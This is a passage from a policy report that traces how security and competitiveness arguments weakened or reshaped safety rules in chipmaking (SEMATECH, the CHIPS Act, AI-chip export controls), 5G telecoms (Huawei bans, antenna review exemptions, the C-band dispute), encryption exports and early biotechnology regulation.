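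SEMATECH's final report gives a different account. It describes recommendations in committee reports for 1993, 1994 and 1995, which did not have the force of law, and says that SEMATECH spent more than Congress suggested, at times more than twice as much. Paterson was writing about a campaign's victory and SEMATECH about its own good conduct, so each had a reason to prefer their version. In both accounts, Congress asked for environmental spending.

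Some useful engineering followed. SEMATECH reported reusing more than 90 percent of certain acids, and it helped write common environmental and safety guidelines for equipment suppliers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1995), the Pentagon's research agency was funding work through SEMATECH to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the $10 million paid for research and didn't require any plant to stop using a chemical or tell its neighbours what it released. By attaching safety to a competitiveness programme, the campaigners had won a budget line, which is easier for an industry to accept than a rule.

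### The CHIPS Act

The next large subsidy was a response to China. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Members of Congress worried about losing ground to China, relying on foreign chips for weapons, and the import problems of the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress again took the first step in a defence bill, the one for fiscal year 2021, which let the commerce secretary subsidise chip plants for "national security and economic competitiveness".

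The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for building and expanding plants. Companies could claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies.

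To qualify for these grants, an applicant had to show that it could largely finance its project, and companies controlled by "foreign entities of concern" could not apply. Recipients also had to accept ten-year limits on expanding advanced chipmaking in China. The department checked each proposal and paid out only as a company reached agreed milestones. In August 2025 the Trump administration dropped Intel's milestones when it converted the company's award into a 9.9 percent government stake.

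Federal subsidies could also trigger an environmental review that a privately funded chip plant might never face. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires an agency to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before it acts. The agency may write a fairly short environmental assessment or, if the effects look significant, a full environmental impact statement. NEPA doesn't forbid pollution, but it requires the agency to consider alternatives and let the public comment, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate.

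### Exempting chip plants from review

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to exempt the plants from review. Republicans in Congress blocked an early attempt to add the exemption to a defence bill, as GZERO Media's *Crunch time for chipmakers* reported. The Senate then passed a separate bill unanimously in December 2023. The House passed it in September 2024 under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, with over 100 Democrats voting against it, according to The Washington Times (2024). Biden signed it on 2 October.

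Under U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a subsidy for a qualifying project no longer counts as a major federal action if any one of three things is true:

- Work on the project began by the end of 2024.
- The subsidy is a loan or a loan guarantee.
- The grant covers no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

Samsung's grant for its Texas plants, about $4.7 billion, was 12.8 percent of the expected investment, too large a share to meet the third condition. A project like that could still qualify by starting early. Another provision exempts a plant next to an existing one from detailed study if it would at most double the developed area. Projects that meet any of the three conditions are also exempt from a federal review of their effects on historic sites.

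An exempt plant may still need review for another reason, such as because it requires a federal permit to fill wetlands. Pollution laws and state permit requirements still apply. If a review goes ahead, the Commerce Department can lead it and reuse earlier studies, including state studies that are at least as rigorous.

Supporters said that reviews would delay construction, and Construction Dive reported the industry's argument that they can take years. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that full impact statements took four and a half years on average, which is a long time in an industry that changes its technology every few years. A review of a plant already under construction would also come too late to influence the decision to build.

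The four-and-a-half-year average probably overstates the delay, because the Commerce Department's chip office also wrote environmental assessments, which are much shorter than full statements. Other problems seem to have mattered more at the funded plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, put off production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers. It delayed its second plant by at least a year, partly because of uncertainty about its subsidy. Samsung moved full production at its new Texas plant from 2024 to 2025, reportedly in part because its subsidy was slow to arrive. The Congressional Research Service says that planning to limit environmental damage may have contributed to some delays, so the supporters' concern had some basis. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that the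 projects seemed to be on track without the bill.

Opponents were most concerned about PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that chipmakers use widely and that researchers have linked to cancer and other illnesses. Sierra Club's *Environmental, Public Health Groups Urge Biden to Veto Microchip Bill* (2024) pointed out that no federal limits applied to releases of PFAS from chip plants into air and water. Losing a review matters less where a pollution law sets a limit, because the limit remains. For PFAS, the review was one of the few ways neighbours could find out what a plant would release. Critics included Ted Smith and Lenny Siegel, who had campaigned for a less toxic chip in 1992. Siegel said that the chip office's assessments had given the public essential information and a chance to suggest improvements.

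The 1992 campaigners gained influence when SEMATECH needed Congress to renew its funding. By 2024 Congress had already committed the money, and the remaining argument was about how fast companies could spend it. Environmental review looked like an obstacle to a national goal, although opponents of the review could have treated clean factories as part of that goal, as Wilson did. A stronger bargain would have tied the subsidy to limits on PFAS or public reporting of releases, since companies that want money have a reason to accept conditions.

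### Chip export controls and their partial reversal

The United States uses subsidies to raise its own chip output and export controls to try to hold down China's. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials argued that the chips would help China's armed forces develop weapons and process intelligence. The rules took effect within two weeks, and the department took public comments afterwards. Export-control law allows this, whereas an environmental regulation would normally be published as a draft first.

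Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions that fell just under the limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the tighter rules. It reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

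The payments are hard to explain on security grounds. A chip that would help the Chinese military would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid the Treasury. The administration's better argument was that the H20 was too weak to be dangerous, but then the government could have allowed its sale without asking for a share of the revenue. The arrangement also raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law forbids fees for licence applications.

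Some legislators wanted stricter terms. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill in December. Its supporters wanted to protect American AI developers from chip shortages, so it too was a competitiveness measure, even though it would have reduced an American company's sales.

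Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a dispute over export controls in which both sides said they wanted the United States to win. Amodei supports tighter controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks thought it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Companies on both sides also had money at stake.

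Amodei and Sacks disagree about what winning means. For Amodei it chiefly means building the most capable systems first, so he sees the number of chips in Chinese data centres as crucial. Sacks wants most of the world to use American technology, so he sees every Chinese company that buys an American chip as a gain. Someone who cared only about national competitiveness would have to judge how fast AI will advance and how soon Chinese firms could make good chips themselves before choosing between these views.

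The evidence supports parts of both cases. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that export controls keep China's computing power for AI substantially below America's. Chinese developers say the shortage is a main constraint, which is the effect supporters of the controls hoped for. Smuggling, renting computers abroad and training on the outputs of American models only partly relieve the shortage.

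But Rhodium also finds that the controls encouraged China to compete differently. Its companies offer cheap models that anyone can download and run, and its government wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027. Even American firms now move routine work to cheap open models. Rhodium suggests that the contest could be decided by factories, wireless networks and raw materials, where China is strong. If so, chip controls may have slowed China where the United States was already ahead and done little elsewhere. That would be a stronger reason to add other policies than to sell China the chips, because more computing power would help Chinese developers too.

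### Applying the four questions to chips

The people who made the security claims were often close to those who would gain from them. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board gave chipmakers a security argument that their trade complaint had lacked, and the companies then received half the cost of their research. Government officials made the case for the 2022 export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. The lost sales remove one reason to suspect the officials' claims, but don't prove them right. In each case the claim was mainly about the country's armed forces or economy. The campaigners against toxic chemicals spoke for workers and neighbours, and used the competitiveness claim to get a hearing.

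Congress accepted the case for subsidies when it voted for them in 1987 and 2022, and it accepted the case for an exemption from environmental review in 2024, over the objections of many Democrats. The export controls needed no new vote because Congress had already given the Commerce Department the power to write them. Chinese buyers and American companies had to comply at once, which puts the controls closer to securitization than any other chip policy. The exemption was ordinary politics, even though security arguments helped to pass it.

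The 1987 law waived contract rules, and the 2024 law exempted many subsidised plants from environmental and historic reviews. Export controls forbade sales without a licence. None of these measures repealed a limit on what a chip plant may release, but opponents of the 2024 law lost a source of information about chemicals for which the federal government had set no limit.

SEMATECH's subsidy ended when the companies no longer wanted it. The chip controls loosened through private bargains between the president and two companies, so they stopped being treated as a security matter without returning to the ordinary politics of public rule-making and votes. The CHIPS Act's money for plants runs out after fiscal year 2026, but the exemption from environmental review has no general end date and would apply to new money for the same programme. I-Connect007's *SIA Urges House Passage of Bipartisan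 Environmental Review and Permitting Reform Legislation* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association has since backed the SPEED Act, a bill to change environmental review well beyond chip plants. The association cites national security and technological leadership, and notes that the bill would also help AI infrastructure projects.

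## Telecoms: banned suppliers and overridden local rules

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, carries far more data than 4G and connects many more devices at once. Its fastest signals travel only short distances, so operators need many small antennas. When the first networks opened around 2019, the Chinese company Huawei was the world's largest maker of network equipment. In April 2019 President Trump called 5G a race the United States would win and said the country could not let anyone else outcompete it. His administration tightened the rules on who could supply the equipment, which made some networks more expensive and slower to build. It also loosened the rules on where antennas could go so that companies could build faster.

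### The American measures against Huawei

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to buy from Huawei or its Chinese competitor ZTE. It feared that the Chinese government could use their equipment for spying or sabotage. The committee published no proof that Huawei had done either, and Huawei denied it. But the argument didn't depend on past misconduct. A supplier keeps updating the software in a network for years, so it could add a hidden way in later, and a Chinese law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. (Officials now raise similar worries about Chinese AI models.)

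Congress acted through the annual defence bill, as it had for semiconductors. Section 889 of the act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018, bars federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. It also bars them from contracting with companies that rely on such equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract, so a firm that sells office furniture to the Pentagon has to check its own phone system.

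In May 2019 the administration went further without a vote. Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to communications technology, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names buyers that American firms may not supply without a licence. Within days the department issued a temporary licence so that rural phone companies could keep their Huawei networks running, and it renewed the licence until August 2020. Trump also suggested that Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China, which is hard to reconcile with a threat serious enough to justify an emergency. The later payments for permission to sell AI chips to China raise a similar doubt.

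The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020 dealt with equipment already in use. It requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcast networks, to publish a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC can add a supplier only after a finding by Congress or a body with security expertise. Carriers may not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and the act set up a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse small carriers for removing it.

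In December 2020, Congress provided $1.9 billion to help carriers replace equipment from banned suppliers. Carriers then asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC accepted about $4.98 billion of those costs, so it could pay only roughly 40 percent of them. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. For years, the government classed the equipment as an unacceptable risk while many carriers kept using it because they could not afford to replace it.

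Protectionism alone doesn't explain the campaign, because no American company made a full range of 5G radio equipment, and the main winners from Huawei's exclusion were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. But American officials also saw the market as a strategic prize. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr complained of China's lead in 5G and suggested that the United States and its allies might buy controlling stakes in Nokia or Ericsson.

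### What British engineers found

Britain had relied on Huawei since 2005, when the phone company BT chose it as a supplier. Britain tried to manage the risk by inspection. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where engineers with British security clearances examined its code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, supervised the work and published an annual report.

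The March 2019 report described poor engineering in detail. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, including versions old enough to have well-known flaws. An engineer who repaired one copy could easily miss the others. The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security, did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

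These are ordinary safety problems. Criminals and Russian spies can exploit bad code as easily as Chinese spies can, and banning one company does not fix bad code from another. Nobody published a comparable examination of Ericsson's or Nokia's products, so the reports could not show whether Huawei was worse than its competitors. Inspection also could not rule out a hidden flaw in a future update.

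In January 2020 the British government decided to accept the risk of using some Huawei equipment. It classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor" and barred it from the core of the network, where the most sensitive functions sit, and from places such as nuclear sites and military bases. Elsewhere it capped Huawei's share at 35 percent. The NCSC's reasoning was partly that, without Huawei, British operators would depend on two suppliers, and a fault or business failure at either could hurt the whole country.

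The US government objected strongly and warned that it might share less intelligence. Thirty-eight Conservative members of Parliament voted in March 2020 for an amendment to exclude high-risk vendors, and the government won by only 24 votes. In July it reversed its decision, barring operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, estimated that the year's restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

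Britain banned Huawei's equipment because a change in American export law had, in effect, made it riskier, not because engineers had since found a Chinese back door. In May 2020 the Commerce Department required a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software, which covered nearly all its advanced chips. Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of judging the security of future equipment. The January decision had depended on that confidence.

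The NCSC's explanation is coherent, but political pressure also favoured the decision. China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong two weeks earlier, the pandemic had soured opinion of China, and the government still needed those Conservative votes for a telecoms security bill. The seven-year deadline for removing the equipment suggests that ministers didn't expect an imminent attack.

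The bill became the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. It lets ministers ban a named supplier and imposes security duties on every operator, whoever made its equipment. Ofcom, the ordinary telecoms regulator, can inspect operators and fine them up to 10 percent of turnover. The argument over one Chinese company thus led to a general safety rule for the kind of weakness the engineers in Banbury had found.

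### Exempting small antennas

While Congress was restricting Huawei in 2018, the FCC was removing obstacles to wireless construction. Since 1990 wireless companies had generally not needed a federal construction permit, but they still had to complete historic and environmental reviews before building. The historic reviews matter to Native American tribes because many burial grounds and sacred sites lie outside tribal land. In March 2018 the FCC gave up its power to require either review for most small antennas. It reasoned that without a federal approval, there was no federal action to review. Congress later took a similar approach with chip plants.

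The two Democratic commissioners dissented. According to TR Daily's *FCC Adopts Wireless Infrastructure Order over Dems' Dissents*, tribal leaders, preservation officers, local governments, environmental advocates and some federal officials had also complained.

In September the commission turned to state and local rules. The FCC's *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) began with a commitment to help ensure that the United States "wins the global race to 5G". It limited what cities could charge for small antennas to roughly their own costs, restricted their rules on appearance, and gave them 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. The FCC argued that high fees in big cities, which no carrier can ignore, used up money that would otherwise build rural networks. For evidence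 of the benefits, it relied on studies industry had submitted. One, from the glass and cable maker Corning, estimated that the order would save $2 billion and lead to $2.4 billion of extra construction.

An article in The National Law Review said the FCC's purpose was to "win the 5G war with China", at the expense of the historic authority of states and cities over land use. Competition with China explained the FCC's hurry, but its legal case rested on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which already forbade local rules that had the effect of prohibiting phone service.

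### What the courts accepted

Judges decide whether an agency acted arbitrarily by checking whether it considered the important evidence and explained its decision, not whether they would have made the same choice. Three rulings applied this test to the FCC.

Tribes and environmental groups challenged the exemption from review in the D.C. Circuit case *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019). The FCC had compared small antennas to pizza boxes and Wi-Fi routers, but the judges pointed out that the exemption also covered new poles up to 50 feet high, and taller ones next to tall structures. The FCC expected that 5G could need 800,000 small installations by 2026. If a fifth of them needed new construction, companies could put up 160,000 towers without review.

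The FCC had also overstated the burden of the reviews. It had long excluded most antennas on existing buildings and towers from individual review, so the new order mainly removed the reviews most likely to find harm. Comments to the commission suggested that only 0.3 or 0.4 percent of tribal reviews found actual or possible harm, and the commission dismissed the benefit of the reviews as negligible. The court noted that, across 800,000 installations, this rate could affect 3,200 tribal sites. Even this rate was probably too low, because cases where a company moved an antenna after a tribe objected were counted as causing no harm.

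The court threw out the exemption but did not decide whether the law required the reviews, and the FCC was free to try again with better reasons. The judges also let stand other changes that reduced the tribes' role in reviewing larger towers. One reaction in Next TV's *Court Vacates FCC Dereg of Cell Tower-Site Reviews*, that the FCC "cannot just scream '5G'", suggests a broader ruling.

Cities were less successful in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), where the judges upheld the fee limits and the deadlines. They accepted that 5G, unlike earlier networks, needs so many installations at once that a fee that looks small for one antenna can add up to a real obstacle. They rejected two of the FCC's limits on local rules about appearance. Judge Daniel Bress dissented on the fees because he thought the FCC had not adequately explained why every charge above cost amounted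 to a prohibition.

A third case concerned the FCC's limits on human exposure to radio waves, which date from 1996 and protect against heating of body tissue. In 2013 the commission asked whether it should revise them, and in 2019 it decided not to. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), a divided D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had given adequate reasons on cancer but not on other possible harms, such as effects on memory or reproduction. The FCC had relied on brief, unexplained statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the evidence showed no danger. The court required the FCC to explain its decision but did not find that phones are harmful at permitted levels.

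*Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Environmental Health Trust, the campaign group that had won the case, was still asking the FCC for the explanation the court had demanded. By then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the lawyers on the group's brief, had become health secretary, and his department was also starting its own study of phone radiation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. 'Very Concerned' About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study*, the FDA had taken down webpages with its older conclusions while the FCC kept its position. This rivalry between agencies reopened the question, but Kennedy is not an ideal judge of the science because he had already taken a side in court.

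Huawei's lawsuits failed. A federal judge in Texas rejected its claim that section 889 punished it without a trial, and in 2021 an appeals court upheld the FCC's ban on spending subsidies on its equipment. In these cases, judges were more willing to question an agency that dropped a protection in the race to 5G than to question Congress or the security agencies about a foreign supplier.

The exemption from review returned in a stronger form. In 2023 Congress narrowed the environmental review law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies that apply it. In August 2025 the FCC voted 3–0 to approve its first proposal under the amended law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Unanimously Votes to Narrow Environmental Review Rules Under Amended NEPA*. On 30 September 2026 the commission voted to cut back its reviews (Neenan 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental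 Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*).

The FCC's draft order, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), would end environmental review for wireless sites that don't need antenna registration, which exists mainly to protect aircraft. These sites include many full-sized towers as well as small antennas. The order's introduction cites cost, delay and the amended law, and does not mention a race. An industry study put the cost of the old environmental and historic rules at more than $2.2 billion over ten years. The FCC's own estimate was much lower, at about $31.5 million a year for the roughly 13,262 large sites that would no longer need environmental review, according to the investors' newsletter *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites* (Gayed, 2026). The rule takes effect on 17 December.

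So the tribes' victory in 2019 gained them time, and the matter did return to ordinary politics, where Congress changed the law and the FCC took public comments. That process guarantees opponents a hearing, but a safety rule may not survive it. The tribes may still keep the historic reviews, which fall under a separate statute. The FCC is asking for comments on those too, and Law360's *FCC To Consult With Tribes On NHPA Rules Covering Telecom* reports that the agency will consult tribal leaders.

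### Aviation regulators and the C-band

The strongest check on the 5G rollout came from another regulator. In early 2021 the FCC finished auctioning the C-band, a set of frequencies that carry 5G data quickly over useful distances. Verizon and AT&T together bid nearly $69 billion. Radio altimeters, which tell pilots and automatic landing systems how high an aircraft is, use slightly higher frequencies. The FCC had concluded that a gap of 220 megahertz was enough to protect altimeters, but in October 2020 RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation, warned that 5G signals could still interfere with many of them.

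AT&T and Verizon planned to switch on their C-band networks on 5 December 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no power over the frequencies but could regulate aircraft. After it issued a warning in November, the companies postponed the launch by a month. On 7 December the FAA ordered pilots not to rely on radio altimeters for certain landings in poor visibility wherever it found a risk of interference. Airlines then faced possible flight cancellations at major airports.

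The transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, asked for another short delay. The companies refused at first, writing that they could not give up control over "world-class and globally competitive communications networks". A day later they agreed to wait. They launched on 19 January 2022, 45 days late, and kept some transmitters near airports switched off. Over the next year and a half, airlines replaced altimeters or fitted them with filters.

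Nobody has traced an accident to C-band signals, and the phone companies pointed out that dozens of countries already used similar frequencies. The FAA replied that some of those countries allowed only weaker signals or kept transmitters further from runways. The lack of accidents doesn't settle the dispute, because American airports had precautions in place from the day service began. The FAA and the FCC could have settled it more cheaply in 2020, before the companies had paid for the frequencies.

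The FAA succeeded where the tribes had struggled because it did not have to persuade the FCC. It had its own statute, its own engineers and an industry that would lose money if flights stopped. It issued the December orders immediately and took comments afterwards. But its officials could counter the appeal to global competitiveness with a specific account of what could go wrong during a landing, and they had the power to act on it.

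### When competitiveness weakened a security rule

In the 1990s American companies used the same kind of argument against the security agencies. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. Mass-market software sold abroad was generally limited to 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to break a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days. The limit helped American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, but it also left foreign customers poorly protected, and software companies complained that these customers would buy from foreign competitors instead.

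In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. The scheme was voluntary, and few people wanted to buy encryption that the government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access.

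Maria Cantwell, then a member of the House and now a leading supporter of AI testing in the Senate, introduced a bill in 1993 to relax limits on encryption exports. She dropped it the next year after Vice President Al Gore promised further study. Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine encryption policy. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption, and recommended easing exports of products with 56-bit keys.

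Thirteen of the 16 members of the council's committee received security clearances and heard classified evidence. They concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without that evidence. This took away the security agencies' best defence, that critics would agree with them if they knew what the agencies knew.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. The government also came under pressure in court, where Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. An appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999. By the time the government changed its position, the court had agreed to rehear the case and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to free encryption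 exports. In January 2000 new rules let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

Industry's complaint about lost sales succeeded partly because the limits on encryption were becoming futile. Strong encryption was already available abroad, and anyone could copy a program over the internet. Companies also had allies in civil liberties groups, which cared more about privacy than market share. Without them, the competitiveness argument would have been easier to dismiss as a plea for profits.

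Export limits on encryption cost companies sales and made their products less secure, so there were both competitive and safety reasons to drop them. Some of the damage outlasted the limits. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade encryption, which software makers had never fully removed, and then break it.

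## Biotechnology: how old laws came to cover a new technology

In biotechnology, competitiveness entered the argument before the United States had decided whether genetic engineering needed its own safety law. For chip plants and phone antennas, by contrast, governments waived or overrode existing safety rules.

In 1973 scientists first inserted a chosen piece of foreign DNA into a bacterium. The technique, called recombinant DNA, raised hopes of cheap insulin and hardier crops, but it also worried some of the people who used it. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He delayed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

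Researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to review the science and discuss how to deal with its possible biohazards, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. These included physical precautions, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

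In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, though companies generally followed them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered a strict law. The guidelines helped prevent that law, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), a chapter in a study for Congress. The NIH then relaxed them as experiments and formal risk studies found no evidence of harm. By the early 1980s more than 85 percent of American work was done at the lowest containment levels.

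### A comparison that left out the benefits of safety rules

The office was mainly interested in competition. It compared the United States with Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, and concluded that the countries with the fewest restrictions and uncertainties would have an advantage in selling biotechnology. It admitted that it had ignored the benefits of regulation. In theory it should have weighed each country's restrictions against the harm they prevented, but the data generally did not exist.

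The comparison gave little support to the idea that strict rules make a country less competitive. Japan, which the office expected to be the leading competitor, had some of the strictest rules. A Japanese company needed government permission to grow engineered organisms in volumes above 20 litres, a necessary step towards selling anything, and only six companies had obtained it. In the United States, a local safety committee could approve the same work. The office expected regulation to have a "moderately important effect" but ranked finance, research funding and trained staff as more important.

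### Dividing biotechnology among old laws

By then the dispute had turned to outdoor experiments. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan to spray potato plants with bacteria that lacked a gene that helps ice form, in the hope of protecting the plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the experiment in 1984 because the NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. An appeals court largely agreed in 1985.

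In the spring of 1984, the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide whether existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology. Its work led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which still shapes American policy. The group sought to balance protection of health and the environment with "sufficient regulatory flexibility to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry", and concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. An earlier draft had stated that how biotechnology was regulated would directly affect the competitiveness of American producers at home and abroad.

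The White House also had reasons unrelated to foreign rivals for relying on existing laws. These laws could protect people immediately, while a new one might take years to pass. A single statute would also have had to cover medicines, crops, pesticides and bacteria that eat toxic waste, which different agencies already regulated. These arguments are serious enough that a government with no interest in exports might have accepted them. But Fogleman (1987) points out in *Regulating Science* that a committee of 18 agencies had earlier concluded that existing statutes did not adequately cover biotechnology research.

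The framework assigns products to agencies according to their use. The FDA handles food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles plants and farm animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides and most other microbes. Regulators are supposed to judge the product, not the process that made it. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, this principle assumed that genetic engineering itself poses no special risks. Conventional breeding carries risks too. American growers withdrew the Lenape potato in 1970 because breeders had accidentally given it high levels of a natural toxin.

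But each agency still needed a legal reason to review a product, and in practice that reason often depended on how the product was made. The EPA treated microbes as "chemical substances" under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals. A microbe counted as new if someone had deliberately combined DNA from two genera, the grouping just above species, and its maker then had to notify the EPA before manufacturing it. The USDA used a law against plant pests to require a permit for any engineered plant that contained DNA from a pest. Many did, because developers used a bacterium that causes plant tumours to carry genes into crops.

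The agencies got a committee to coordinate their scientific definitions, but it had no power to supervise the agencies. Hoffmann (1989) describes it as weaker than the board the White House first proposed.

### The Quayle council and the EPA's missing rule

The EPA needed a regulation to put its part of the framework fully into effect. In May 1988 it sent a draft to the White House budget office, and the coordinating committee objected that requiring notice for every combination of genera would cover many harmless organisms. According to GAO's *Delays in and Status of EPA's Efforts to Issue a TSCA Regulation* (1992), the EPA replied that nobody could predict which combinations would be risky. It planned to briefly review all new organisms, let most through and concentrate on the few that might do harm. The committee wanted a rule based on risk but did not explain how the EPA should write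 one. The EPA withdrew its draft in February 1989.

A month later President Bush established the Council on Competitiveness under Vice President Dan Quayle, to reduce the burden of regulation and promote American competitiveness. BioWorld described the council as having "no direct authority, but considerable influence". The council set up a biotechnology group in January 1990, and from June it settled disputes over draft regulations.

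In February 1992 the White House issued a policy that the council's group had helped to write. Agencies were to oversee the release of a biotechnology product only when evidence showed that its risk was unreasonable. That standard is hard to meet for a new organism, because the company usually has most of the evidence and an agency without oversight may be unable to demand it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Loosens Controls on Biotech Industry*, Bush expected the policy to help a $4 billion industry grow to $50 billion by the end of the decade. Douglas Hopkins, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, warned that escaped organisms, unlike chemicals, can reproduce.

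The industry's response was mixed. Roger Salquist, who ran the crop company Calgene, called loosening the regulations "a nonsense issue" and said the system was working, though he welcomed an end to needless delays. Trade associations told GAO that they could not plan or raise money without a final EPA rule. White House officials who wanted to protect companies from regulation were thus prolonging the uncertainty those companies complained about. The dispute was also hard for outsiders to follow. The council refused GAO an interview and documents, according to GAO's *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992), although GAO got most of the papers elsewhere.

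Bill Clinton abolished the council when he took office in January 1993. The EPA finished its rule in 1997, 13 years after starting it, and went back to the 1986 definition, which was based on combining genetic material from different genera.

### Engineered food without compulsory review

In May 1992 the FDA announced its policy on food from new plant varieties. American law requires approval for food additives but exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe. The FDA presumed that the genes added to crops, and most of what they produce, fell within this exemption. According to Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy*, companies could sell a product without submitting it for review. The FDA made exceptions for substances that differed greatly from those already in food, and wanted special care where a crop contained a gene from a common allergen or higher levels of a natural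 toxin.

Quayle announced the policy as part of the administration's programme of regulatory relief. The FDA also had scientific reasons for it, and both motives could have played a part. *Another rejection of Quayle* (Herbst, 1993) reported that the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, assured Congress in 1993 that the policy did not carry Quayle's legacy. Internal memos released in a later lawsuit showed that some FDA scientists had disagreed with treating genetic engineering like ordinary breeding. A federal judge upheld the policy in 2000, mainly because courts defer to agencies on scientific questions.

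Since 1996 the FDA has offered companies a formal consultation before they market a crop, and developers have almost always used it. This voluntary system has sometimes worked as its supporters hoped. In the mid-1990s the seed company Pioneer added a Brazil-nut gene to soybeans to make a better animal feed. Scientists working with the company found that the gene's protein caused reactions in blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts, and Pioneer dropped the product. But because the system was voluntary, a company with less to lose could have skipped the test.

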